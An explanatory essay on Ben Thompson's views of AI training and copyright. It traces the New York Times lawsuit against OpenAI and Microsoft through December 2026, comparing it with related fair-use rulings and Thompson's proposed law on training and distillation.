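# Ben Thompson of Stratechery on AI training data, copyright and the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI

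## Ben Thompson, the Times lawsuit and the fair use test

Ben Thompson is an American analyst who writes Stratechery, a subscription newsletter on the business strategy of technology companies. Since January 2024 he has argued that AI companies may lawfully train their models on copyrighted text without permission. He also thinks the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for doing so, stands to gain from the technology. The lawsuit depends on fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges apply it case by case, weighing four factors. As of early December 2026, the judge, Sidney Stein of the federal district court in Manhattan, had not ruled on fair use.

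### Thompson and the Aggregator

Thompson interned at Apple and then worked at Microsoft, which he left in 2013 to write independently. He publishes some articles free and sends the rest to paying subscribers, most of whom run, work for or invest in technology companies. He also interviews executives he covers. Stratechery's *Copyrights*, an index of his writing on the subject, includes an interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Thompson acknowledges that he is not a lawyer, but he is a publisher who lives on subscriptions, the business model he credits for the Times's strength.

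Thompson's views on publishers rest on Aggregation Theory, which he set out in 2015. Before the internet, a newspaper had power because it owned presses and delivery trucks, and advertisers who wanted to reach readers in its city had to pay it. The internet cut the cost of distribution to almost nothing, so anyone could publish. Readers then had far more than they could sort through, and their attention became scarce. A company that sorts the supply well draws users, the users draw suppliers, and the larger supply draws still more users. Thompson calls such a company an Aggregator, and Google is his standard example. The websites that supply it become interchangeable, since a searcher who cannot find one paper's account of a story clicks on another's. He thinks a publisher can escape this by becoming a destination site, which readers go to directly, and charging for the regular delivery of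 something they value. In his view, the Times has done this better than any other newspaper. In his first essay on the lawsuit, Stratechery's *The New York Times’ AI Opportunity*, he therefore objected that the Times was treating its archive as the source of its value, when he thinks that value lies in what it produces each day.

### What the Times alleged

The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI on 27 December 2023. It alleged that they had copied millions of its articles, including investigations, opinion pieces, reviews and how-to guides, to build chatbots that now compete with it, and that they had given its work particular emphasis in training. The Times sought "billions of dollars" in statutory and actual damages, without naming an exact sum. The German broadcaster DW reported in *ChatGPT* that the Times also asked for the destruction of ChatGPT and other models trained on its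 work. OpenAI complains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the suit arrived without warning during good-faith talks. The Times has since licensed its articles to another AI developer, Amazon.

The suit combines claims about quite different acts, and a good defence to one may be no defence to another.

**Copying in training** happens before any user types a question. A developer makes copies when gathering text, storing it and feeding it to the model. In their 2026 court papers, the Times and its fellow publishers traced their articles to WebText, a dataset OpenAI built for an early model, to its successor WebText2, and to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They also named the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a research collection of more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007. According to PPC Land, a trade news site for marketers, users of that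 collection had to agree to use it for non-commercial work on language. OpenAI disputes much of this history. In the filing summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), it denies fine-tuning its GPT-3 model on the corpus and says it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' sites and did not bypass paywalls.

The regurgitation claim is that a model's output repeats a passage from its training data, word for word or nearly so. The Times attached a hundred examples to its complaint as Exhibit J. It concluded from them that if a model can recite an article, its parameters must contain a copy of the article or a work derived from it. The law firm Akin Gump highlighted this conclusion on the day of filing, in *New York Times Accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of Copyright Infringement* (2023).

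A chatbot can also answer from an article outside its training data by fetching the page when the user asks. The lawyers call this "grounding" or retrieval-augmented generation, and OpenAI's version is called Browse. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT turns the user's question into a search query and sends it to Microsoft's Bing, which returns links and short snippets. ChatGPT then fetches the pages that look relevant and writes an answer with links to its sources. OpenAI says that in more than 96 percent of the disputed instances the process stopped at the snippets. It also claims an implied licence. In March 2023 it told website owners how to block its browsing agent through robots.txt, the file in which a site lists what crawlers may fetch. Times employees discussed the announcement on 1 April, but the paper did not put a hard block in place until April 2024. The publishers reply that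 copyright does not require them to opt out.

In January 2024, Thompson divided the AI copyright cases into two parts, inputs and outputs. Retrieval doesn't fit neatly into either, because the article is an input, but the chatbot fetches it to produce a single answer, which may spare the user a visit to the publisher's site. Much of what has changed in the Times case since then concerns retrieval.

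### The four factors

Fair use is a defence, so the party that did the copying has to make it out. US copyright law gives judges four factors to weigh:

- **Purpose and character of the use.** Did the copier use the work for a new purpose or give it a new character, which lawyers call transformative use, and was the use commercial?
- **Nature of the work.** Is the original closer to fact, which copyright protects more thinly, or to invention?
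- **Amount taken.** How much of the work did the copier take, and how important was that part to the whole?
- **Market effect.** How far does the copying harm the market for the original, or its value?

There is no formula for weighing these factors, and judges have wide discretion, so outcomes are hard to predict. Thompson thought the first two factors favoured OpenAI. On the third, he pointed to the Google Books case, in which an appeals court had allowed Google to scan entire books for a search tool. On the fourth, he believed the Times had misunderstood its own interests.

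His tally treats the technology as a single use, whereas the publishers want the judge to apply the test separately to each act of copying. Kint (2026), in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it*, makes this demand most forcefully, but he heads Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, and writes as an advocate. The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither party, also separates the acts. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported that the foundation told the court that training was likely fair use but that answers reproducing fetched pages likely are not.

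### The case up to December 2026

OpenAI first tried to have the suit thrown out. Stein refused on 26 March 2025 and gave his reasons on 4 April, which IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) sets out claim by claim. He let the main infringement claims go ahead, including those over copying more than three years old. He also kept the contributory infringement claim, which would hold the companies liable for what their users did with the chatbots. He permanently dismissed a claim that the companies had unfairly misappropriated the news. He also dismissed the claim that OpenAI had stripped copyright notices from articles in breach of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, but allowed the Times to plead it again.

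That same month, the federal panel that combines related lawsuits sent a dozen of them, including the Times case, to Stein in Manhattan. OpenAI had asked the panel to combine them in northern California. The newspapers now share a judge with the Authors Guild and a group of book authors. The news plaintiffs are the Times, the publishers of the New York Daily News and seven other papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept, and Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and IGN.

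In October 2025, in the authors' part of the litigation, Stein held that a jury could find some ChatGPT outputs substantially similar to George R. R. Martin's novels because they borrowed his setting, plot and characters. He contrasted them with outputs he had considered in the news cases, which, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), "merely summarized non-copyrightable elements" of an article. Facts can't be copyrighted, so a chatbot that restates the news in different words is harder to challenge than one that retells a novel, regardless of its effect on a newspaper's traffic. In December, Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2025) also dismissed two claims and part of another in the Ziff Davis suit but let three more continue.

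In March 2026 the Supreme Court's ruling in another case, *Cox v. Sony*, weakened the contributory claim. The court held that an internet provider is not liable for its customers' piracy merely because it fails to cut them off. The Times revised its complaint, and by late June direct infringement was central to the dispute, according to World IP Review's *New York Times reframes OpenAI suit, sharpens focus on Microsoft*. On 9 July the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of withholding evidence. Stein dismissed more claims on 6 August. Three claims remain against OpenAI, according to *judge stein*, a running log of the case on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, whose author has filed a brief in favour of fair use.

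On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department told Stein that training AI models is generally fair use. (Some press accounts give 3 September, but the court's stamp on the document is dated 1 September.) This appears to be the first time the federal government has taken a position in the AI training cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The statement does not bind the judge, and the news publishers have asked him to give it little weight.

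Three days later both sides moved for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on claims where the material facts are not in dispute. OpenAI asked Stein to find that its training and Browse are fair use, and Microsoft asked for judgment on every claim against it. The publishers asked him to hold the companies liable for copying at five stages: acquiring the articles, training, grounding, outputs, and a fifth redacted in the public version of their brief. Kint infers from the surrounding text that the fifth involves copies that passed between OpenAI and Microsoft.

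By OpenAI's count, the publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million works. The Times accounts for 6,030,928 articles, dated from 1928 to 2024. OpenAI says the publishers' experts place only 6.3 million of the total in the training data. The Times and the Daily News group are asking for a ruling now only on articles where the companies' copy contains at least 80 percent of the article's three-word sequences and shares a run of 16 words with it. They would leave the rest to a jury.

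The count matters because US law ordinarily lets a copyright owner claim at least \$750 for each infringed work, without proving any loss. If each Times article is a work, the minimum is about \$4.5 billion. OpenAI disputes that reading, and the alternative is to count each issue of the paper as one work. The Times printed at most about 35,000 daily issues over those years, so the minimum would be about \$26 million. The demand for "billions" therefore depends heavily on what counts as a work, which is unrelated to AI.

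Each side answered the other on 23 October. The publishers' 76-page reply, which PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises, treats both training and retrieval as copying that serves the same purpose as the original articles, which is to bring news to readers. OpenAI says the publishers are conflating training with browsing. It has a procedural point, because the publishers' own motion against it covers only training. They had held back their grounding and output claims against OpenAI until the court dealt with the alleged withholding of evidence. In November Stein told them to bring those claims forward by the 25th if they meant to pursue them at this stage, with the last reply due on 18 December. If the publishers win their September motion, the ruling against OpenAI would therefore not cover Browse or the chatbot's outputs.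 The ruling against Microsoft could go beyond training, because the same motion includes the grounding and output claims against Microsoft. OpenAI has asked for a ruling that would clear Browse as well.

Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties on 6 November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). In September, Axios expected him to decide within months whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027 (*Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, 2026).

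### Thompson's main pieces on the subject

Stratechery's index of Thompson's copyright writing doesn't give dates. Except for the first and last entries, the dates below are inferred from the events he was discussing or from the order of the index. Titles with several headings are subscriber updates, and their descriptions here rely only on Stratechery's public summaries.

- **8 January 2024, "The New York Times' AI Opportunity":** the Times stands to benefit most from language models, because it has remade itself as an internet business.
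- **February 2025, "Super Bowl Ratings, Netflix to Bid on F1?, Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence":** the last part takes up a court case about AI, brought by the owner of a legal research service.
- **June 2025, "Training AI is Fair Use, Product Protection Versus LLM Liability, Piracy and Competition":** Thompson counts the earliest major ruling on AI and copyright as a victory for AI developers, and as a model that Congress could build on.
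- **October 2025, "An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay and the AI Buildout":** Altman discusses OpenAI's spending on infrastructure and its plans for ChatGPT.
- **December 2025, "Disney and OpenAI, Totems in an AI World, Google Versus the World":** Disney's deal with OpenAI is a sign of how durable Disney's assets are.
- **2026, "Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?":** the leading American labs will be fine, but the United States needs open models of its own.
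- **October 2026, "Game Decompilation, Is This Legal?, A Well-Trodden Path":** hobbyists are rebuilding the source code of video games from the finished programs, but new games and greater personalisation are the real risk to the industry.

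## Whether training on copyrighted text is fair use

Thompson's defence of training fills a single paragraph of his January 2024 Stratechery essay on the Times lawsuit. He calls the answer obvious. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. What goes into a model and what comes out of it are separate legal questions.
2. A person may read copyrighted text, including the Times, and let it influence what they write.
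3. A model does the same thing at a far larger scale.
4. If scale turns it into a different kind of act, legislators should write new law. Judges should not change the meaning of the old one.

He concludes that a copyright claim has to rest on an output that matches the original. He cites an early ruling in a suit that the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors brought against Meta. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected their theory that every answer from Meta's model infringed their books because Meta had copied the books to train it. That ruling was only about outputs, and if inputs and outputs are separate questions, copying for training needs its own defence. Chhabria did not decide whether Meta could lawfully copy the books for training until June 2025, when he ruled in Meta's favour in the same case (*Kadrey v. Meta*).

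### Readers make no copies

Copyright gives an owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work in copies. Reading an article doesn't reproduce it, but training a model on it does, because the developer has to store the text and make further copies to feed through the model. A person who photocopied six million newspaper articles in order to read them would also need a fair use defence. Thompson remarks in a footnote that the Times is also attacking "intermediary outputs during training" and calls this an interesting exception, but he doesn't discuss it further, though it is the Times's main claim.

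The analogy to human learning works for material that copyright doesn't protect. Nobody owns facts, ideas or the conventions of a news report, so a model that learns these from the Times takes nothing the paper could have stopped a human reader from taking. But the copies a developer makes to train the model still need a legal justification.

Thompson also assumes in his fourth premise that the old law has a fixed meaning for scale to disturb, but fair use has never had one. When Congress wrote fair use into statute in 1976, the House report said it did not intend to freeze the doctrine "during a period of rapid technological change" and left judges to adapt it case by case. Scale is already part of the test, since the Supreme Court has said that judges may ask what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. A judge who gives weight to the number of articles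 OpenAI copied is therefore applying existing law. Thompson's objection would be stronger if he limited it to judges inventing a new kind of harm.

### What the Google Books case allows

The argument that training is transformative doesn't depend on a human reader. Its best support is *Authors Guild v. Google*, a 2015 decision by the federal appeals court for New York that binds Judge Stein. Google had scanned whole books from partner libraries without the authors' permission. It used the scans for a search tool that showed people which books contained a phrase, along with short snippets, and it let each library download copies of the books it had supplied. The court considered the search, the snippets and the library copies separately and approved all three.

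Thompson relies on the case for the first and third factors. On the first, Google had copied books for a new purpose, helping people find information about them, and its profit motive did not rule out fair use. Thompson considers language models "clearly transformative" in the same way. On the third, the court reasoned that the amount copied matters less than how much the public can then read as a substitute for the original, which helps OpenAI even though it copied entire articles. His view that the second factor also favours OpenAI is reasonable for news reports but weaker for opinion pieces and reviews.

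Google's scans helped people find books, whereas a language model writes its own text, sometimes on the same subject as an article it learned from. Thompson acknowledges another difference, which is that OpenAI sells access to its model while Google never sold its scans. The court also relied on Google's limits on snippets, which kept readers from piecing together a usable copy. OpenAI's answer on the third factor therefore depends on how much of the articles its models reproduce for users, which complicates Thompson's first premise. It would be hard to call the copying transformative if ChatGPT routinely reproduced Times articles for anyone who asked about the news, but if it does so only rarely, and under odd prompting, the training and the output can be judged separately.

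In Google Books and similar cases, a company copied whole works as an intermediate step and showed the public little or none of them. Judges ruled that it was fair use for a plagiarism checker to store students' essays, and for a games company to copy console code to learn how to make compatible games. Judges in the 2025 AI rulings disagreed over whether training should be treated like these cases.

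### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over books it had collected. It had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries and had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It kept the files in a central library and trained models on some of them.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled that the training was fair use and "spectacularly" transformative. Much like Thompson, he reasoned that making people pay each time they drew on a book they had once read would be "unthinkable". But he used this analogy to describe the purpose of the copying, and still considered whether fair use excused the copies. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave readers any of their text, so Alsup could rule on training without evidence of copied outputs, which the Times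 has presented to Stein.

Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use and held that later training did not excuse it. Anthropic therefore faced a trial over the downloads, and it settled for \$1.5 billion. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement received final court approval in July 2026 and requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. The money settles claims over piracy, and Alsup had already found the training lawful, so Mills is wrong to call the sum a benchmark for training on unlicensed material.

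Thompson's division into inputs and outputs leaves out how a developer obtained the text, the issue over which Anthropic paid \$1.5 billion. That figure isn't a direct guide to what OpenAI might owe in the news cases, because the publishers trace their articles mostly to web archives. But their complaint about the Annotated Corpus also concerns how OpenAI obtained text, and they want Stein to treat acquisition separately from training, as Alsup did.

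### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Four months before *Bartz*, a judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had built an AI search engine for lawyers. A user typed a legal question in plain language and Ross returned passages from court opinions, which are free for anyone to copy. The system needed examples to learn which passages answered which questions, so Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos. Each contained a question and four to six passages, which the drafters labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant.

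The drafters used headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service, for many of the questions. A headnote is an editor's short summary of a legal point in an opinion, with a link to the passage it came from. The "great" answers were usually the passages Westlaw had linked. Ross's customers never saw the headnotes.

In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross had infringed 2,243 of the headnotes and that its use was not fair. According to the law firm Klehr, he found that the second and third factors favoured Ross, but that the first and fourth, which he considered the most important, favoured Thomson Reuters. Ross lost despite winning two of the three factors that Thompson awards to OpenAI. It had argued that it only converted the headnotes into numerical data behind the scenes, but Bibas rejected the comparison with older intermediate-copying cases, many of which, the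 law firm FKKS notes, concerned software.

He had less to say about Google Books. The commentary *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) finds that his opinion makes only one real attempt to distinguish that case, by noting that Ross retrieved judicial opinions for its users much as Westlaw does. That point is about competition and doesn't explain why copying to learn patterns has a different character when a rival does it.

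Ross appealed before trial, and on 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia affirmed. This was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised its product against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched. She accepted that training was an intermediate step, but found the use "minimally transformative at best" because the step served a rival research platform (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). The court also found a fast-developing market for licensing headnotes as training data, and Thomson Reuters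 was already using them to train its own search tool.

The facts of the Ross case differ greatly from those of ChatGPT. Ross's system generated no text, and Ross trained it on one company's material to do that company's job. The ruling also doesn't bind Stein. But Madigan (2026), writing for a rights holders' group in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks the reasoning will carry over to generative AI cases. Authors Alliance makes a more basic objection in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Some legal points can be put in so few ways that nobody should own the wording, and the group thinks the court got that doctrine wrong.

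*Ross* counts against the reader analogy. A law student is allowed to study Westlaw's headnotes, learn which passages answer which questions, and then set up a rival service. If a machine that learns is like a person who learns, Ross should have won. Both courts looked instead at the copies and at what the finished product was for. Under that approach, OpenAI is well placed to defend training a general model that drafts emails and writes code, but it has a harder case where the product is a chatbot that answers questions about the day's news.

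### The Justice Department and the publishers

The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) gave Stein a more careful version of Thompson's case. It concedes that training makes copies, but argues that fair use applies to each use separately, as it did in Google Books, and that training has its own purpose. A newspaper writes articles to inform or entertain readers, while OpenAI copies them so that a model can learn statistical patterns in language. Training by itself shows nothing to the public, so it can't replace an article. If a model later reproduces an article, that is a different use, which a judge can consider separately.

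The department's own example of a human learner is the writer Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to see how the sentences worked. This is a better example than Thompson's because typing out a story makes a copy. The lawyers use it for a narrower purpose, to show how strange it would be if Didion had owed Hemingway money for every competing book she later published. The example is little help to a judge considering a company that copies millions of articles to build a commercial product.

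The department's remaining arguments are about policy. It says that if developers needed licences, only the largest technology companies could afford them, most of the money would go to old media companies with big archives, and foreign competitors that ignore American copyright would gain. Yet it takes no position on whether a licensing system is feasible. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Vivek Shah, chief executive of Ziff Davis, finds the department's position muddled. The two positions are compatible, because a licensing system can be feasible and still costly. But without an estimate of the cost, Stein cannot judge how much harm a licensing requirement would do. Fischer and Flynn also report that the filing surprised the Copyright Office and the patent office.

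The Times replied that the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the people whose work they had taken. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that AI companies and creators could both thrive if the companies paid, according to ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). The news publishers then filed a 21-page answer in court, summarised in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026). Their best point is that the department filed days before the summary judgment motions, and so had not seen the parties' evidence, even though it acknowledges that fair use depends on the facts of each case. They add that licences already exist and that the fees are small compared with what AI developers spend.

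Two of their other complaints are weaker. They say the department failed to engage with the Copyright Office's May 2025 report on AI training. The department did ignore the office's view on copying from pirate sources, but it attacked the report's theory of market harm in a long footnote. They also say the department departed from a March 2026 White House framework that encouraged licensing. In that framework, the White House asked Congress to consider making collective licensing possible without deciding when anyone needs a licence, and stated that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law.

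Ross had cited the Justice Department's statement to the Philadelphia court, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The court ruled for Thomson Reuters within the month.

### Thompson's proposed law

In July 2026, in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Thompson asked Congress to pass a law declaring that collecting data to train models is fair use. The law would also bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least where the customer is an American company.

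Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The leading American labs forbid customers to do this. Thompson thinks Chinese labs do it anyway and benefit a good deal, especially in the late stage of training, when a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They can use an American model as a teacher and skip much of the expensive work of building practice tasks.

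American companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have to respect the labs' terms. So they distill Chinese open models, meaning they train on those models' outputs, and the Chinese models were themselves distilled from American ones. Thompson would rather the American companies distilled the labs' models directly. He thinks a ban on distillation is nearly unenforceable because it looks like ordinary use of a model. He also asks who is wronged by it, given that the labs built their own models by distilling the open internet.

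Under Thompson's proposed bargain, the labs would get legal protection for training on copyrighted text, and in return everyone else could learn from the resulting models. In 2024 he had said that anyone troubled by the scale of training should ask for a new law. He now wanted a new law himself, but to protect training from legal challenge.

Taken literally, his first clause would permit more than the courts have. "Collecting data" includes Anthropic's downloading of pirated books, the one part of its conduct that Alsup refused to excuse. The clause would also have allowed Ross to train on Westlaw's headnotes. Thompson writes of the open internet, so he may intend neither result, but a statute would have to define what counts as the open internet.

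Thompson predicts that the labs will "kick and scream", and they have reason to, because *Bartz* and the Justice Department's support suggest that they may win the right to train without giving up anything. The offer is most valuable to a lab that expects to lose in court, and it would be worth much less if Stein ruled for OpenAI. Labs that accepted it would also give up part of their head start. Thompson quotes the investors Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, who think that distillation closes the costly last gap between a strong model and a leading one, and that enforcement could at least make distillation slower and more expensive. Thompson replies that the labs will prosper anyway, because they stay months ahead and can serve their models cheaply.

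The labs could also argue that distillation differs from what they did to the web. Their customers agree to terms before using the service, and a distiller is usually building a direct substitute, which is why Ross lost. Limiting the right to distill to American companies would not keep the benefit in the United States, because Chinese labs could download any open-weight model those companies released.

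Writers and publishers would supply the text in this bargain, but neither the labs nor the open-model developers who gained from the second clause would owe them anything for training on it. The Times's answer to the Justice Department applies more strongly here, because a statute would end the claim that now gives publishers some leverage in licensing talks. Thompson would probably reply, as he argued in 2024, that a publisher's archive matters less than its daily output. That may be true of the Times, but it is a poor answer for a novelist, or for Westlaw, whose headnotes are valuable because editors have accumulated them for so long.

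## Copied outputs and harm to the market for journalism

### Exhibit J

Thompson thought the most important part of the Times's filing was Exhibit J, which contained a hundred examples of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reproducing Times articles. Earlier plaintiffs, such as Silverman, had failed to show a model producing anything close to their books.

In each example, the Times gave the model the opening of an article and printed the model's continuation beside the real one. Thompson reprinted the first example in his January 2024 Stratechery essay and judged the two texts to be the same. The Times ran these tests in a sandbox, but its complaint also showed ChatGPT outputting an article piece by piece when a user kept asking for the next paragraph.

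Twelve days after the filing, Thompson tried to repeat the first example and failed. He also failed with other Times articles and with text from elsewhere, though he described his testing as limited. He concluded that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

It is less clear what OpenAI had fixed. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million chat logs from before it installed a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A filter stops a passage from reaching the user but doesn't remove it from the model. If a filter blocked Thompson's attempts, his test is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 still contained the articles.

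Exhibit J doesn't show how many attempts the Times needed to get its hundred examples, and a hundred successes in two hundred tries would mean something very different from a hundred in a million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI was still asking for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and wanted to question the consultant who had worked on it.

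### The photocopier and Napster

Thompson also asked who was at fault for the copies, and thought it wrong to hold a tool liable merely because a user with a very unusual prompt can make it do something unlawful. He wrote that the Times would hardly sue Xerox if the paper photocopied an article, and that nobody blames Apple because an iPhone can turn any web page into a PDF and send it to a friend.

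American law has a version of this idea. In 2008 the federal appeals court for New York held that when a subscriber recorded a programme on a cable company's remote video recorder, the subscriber made the copy, even though the company owned the machines and chose the channels.

But a photocopier contains no text until a user supplies a page. In Exhibit J, the Times supplied the start of each article, and GPT-4 could produce the rest only because OpenAI had trained it on that text. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Dorrell in *The AI copyright question has no easy answers* that the examples show the models learned the reporters' "specific expression" as well as the facts. The cable case is a closer comparison because the company also supplied the material, but the subscriber chose a particular programme, which the company had a licence to carry. A ChatGPT user might receive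 a passage from the Times without having asked for it or knowing where it came from. Neither comparison covers the copies OpenAI made for training, before any user was involved.

Thompson also compared OpenAI with Napster, the music-sharing service that lost in court largely because it knew what people mainly used it for. OpenAI, by contrast, had moved quickly to close a loophole. That contrast is fair, but Napster, which left the songs on its users' computers, was liable for helping those users infringe. Knowledge is central to that kind of claim, whereas a company that makes the copies itself can infringe without knowing it. Since *Cox v. Sony* weakened the contributory claim, the Times has relied mainly on direct infringement, where OpenAI's good faith affects the size of any damages more than whether it is liable.

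### How often ChatGPT copies articles

By September 2026 both sides had run large-scale tests for regurgitation. The figures below, including those from the publishers' tests, come from OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026).

| Who tested | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Searched 20 million real ChatGPT conversations | 24 word-for-word matches |
| OpenAI's expert | Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles, with more than 68,000 outputs | No matches |
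| OpenAI's expert | More than 9,400 prompts designed to force copying from 19 articles | 2.3 percent of the text on average |
| Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | More than 250 million prompts, using models and settings closed to ordinary ChatGPT users | Parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles, and on average under 4.4 percent of each of those |

The longest matches the brief mentions were 29 and 43 words long. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 matches. Matches this short and rare could not make ChatGPT a substitute for a newspaper. OpenAI points out that the plaintiffs in the Google Books case extracted 16 percent of a book and still lost.

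The filter may not explain why matches are so rare. The experts' opening reports identified 68 alleged cases in 108 million conversations, according to PPC Land. The 108 million figure equals the sample of 20 million plus the 88 million older logs, so the search probably included conversations from before the filter.

The forced tests are less favorable to OpenAI. Their rate of 2.6 percent would come to about 157,000 articles if applied to the Times's six million. That is an upper limit, and the tests usually recovered only a little of each article. The result still supports the Times's claim that some of its text remains inside the models, though how often users see that text is a separate question.

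The publishers say the sample is unreliable. OpenAI had wanted to search its logs and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers, but Stein upheld an order for all 20 million, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. In their July 2026 sanctions motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, replacing millions of the logs they had asked for, and redacting the rest so heavily that they were useless. They want Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. Their own experts found similar rates in ChatGPT conversations, but that doesn't show the rates are accurate if the sample is skewed. For it to be skewed, the missing logs would have to differ from the surviving ones, perhaps because people who use ChatGPT to get around paywalls delete more of their chats. Unless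 the publishers can show such a difference, the evidence favours Thompson's view that copying of this kind takes unusual effort.

### Articles fetched on request

Those tests concern what a model has memorized. A model that uses retrieval doesn't need to have memorized an article, because the software supplies the text while the model writes the answer.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, based its brief of 29 October 2026 on this difference. It accepts that training is probably fair use, and it argues that copying a page from a website shouldn't count as a "use" under copyright law. If the court agreed, the publishers' claim over acquisition would fail. But *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the foundation wants chatbots that reproduce fetched pages to obey the licence of each site they copy. Wikipedia's licence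 requires credit and requires anyone who adapts its text to share the result on the same terms.

The Wikimedia Foundation has interests on both sides, because Wikipedia's editors use AI tools to detect vandalism but also need newspapers to cite. In a post quoted in The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit*, the foundation warned that blanket fair use could produce "a more closed web" with too few secondary sources. The foundation's remedy would suit Wikipedia better than the Times, which wants payment and control as well as credit.

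OpenAI replies that Browse doesn't reproduce pages. It says the software takes a limited excerpt from each page, doesn't show that excerpt to the user, and restricts how many words from any one source can appear in the answer. The user sees mostly facts, which nobody owns. If that description is accurate, Wikimedia's objection applies to fewer answers than its brief implies. OpenAI would still have to justify the internal copy, which serves a purpose close to the newspaper's. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) highlights the publishers' quotation of Microsoft's lead counsel, who said that chatbots are "actually designed to answer your question".

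Thompson's photocopier analogy fits retrieval poorly. Someone using a photocopier chooses what to copy, but when a person asks ChatGPT about a hurricane, OpenAI's software chooses the sources, requests the pages and writes the reply.

Thompson's theory of what a newspaper sells also implies that retrieval is a more serious threat to the Times than training. He believes the paper's value lies in what it publishes each day, and retrieval takes that daily output. Training on the Times articles in the case would do the paper little harm, because most of them are old. OpenAI says that more than 95 percent predate OpenAI's founding in 2015, and that two-thirds predate 1981.

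### Whether an unreliable web helps the Times

Thompson mainly argues that the Times has the fourth factor backwards. He starts with Wirecutter, the paper's product-review site, which earns a commission when readers buy something through its links. In its complaint, the Times argues that someone who learns Wirecutter's favourite cordless vacuum from a chatbot has little reason to visit the site. Thompson finds this more persuasive than the idea that people would read the Times through ChatGPT.

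The Times then gave an example in which GPT-4, asked for Wirecutter's recommended office chairs, named the right top four but added two that Wirecutter had never recommended. Thompson thought this undid the Times's argument, because if 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong and nobody can tell which, a careful buyer has to go to the source. He expected that as unreliable AI text spread across the web, readers would place more value on destination sites they trusted, and the Times would gain.

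The two complaints are compatible, and each describes a harm to the Times. One reader gets Wirecutter's actual chair recommendation from the chatbot and never visits the site, so Wirecutter loses a commission. Another gets an invented recommendation and blames Wirecutter for a bad chair. Thompson's conclusion follows only if readers suspect an error and check, and they have little reason to do that when the answer is fluent and four of its chairs are correct.

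In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20 percent. Sourcing was the most common problem, so live access to the web had not made the assistants dependable. But the study tested assistants from mid-2025, and today's models are much stronger.

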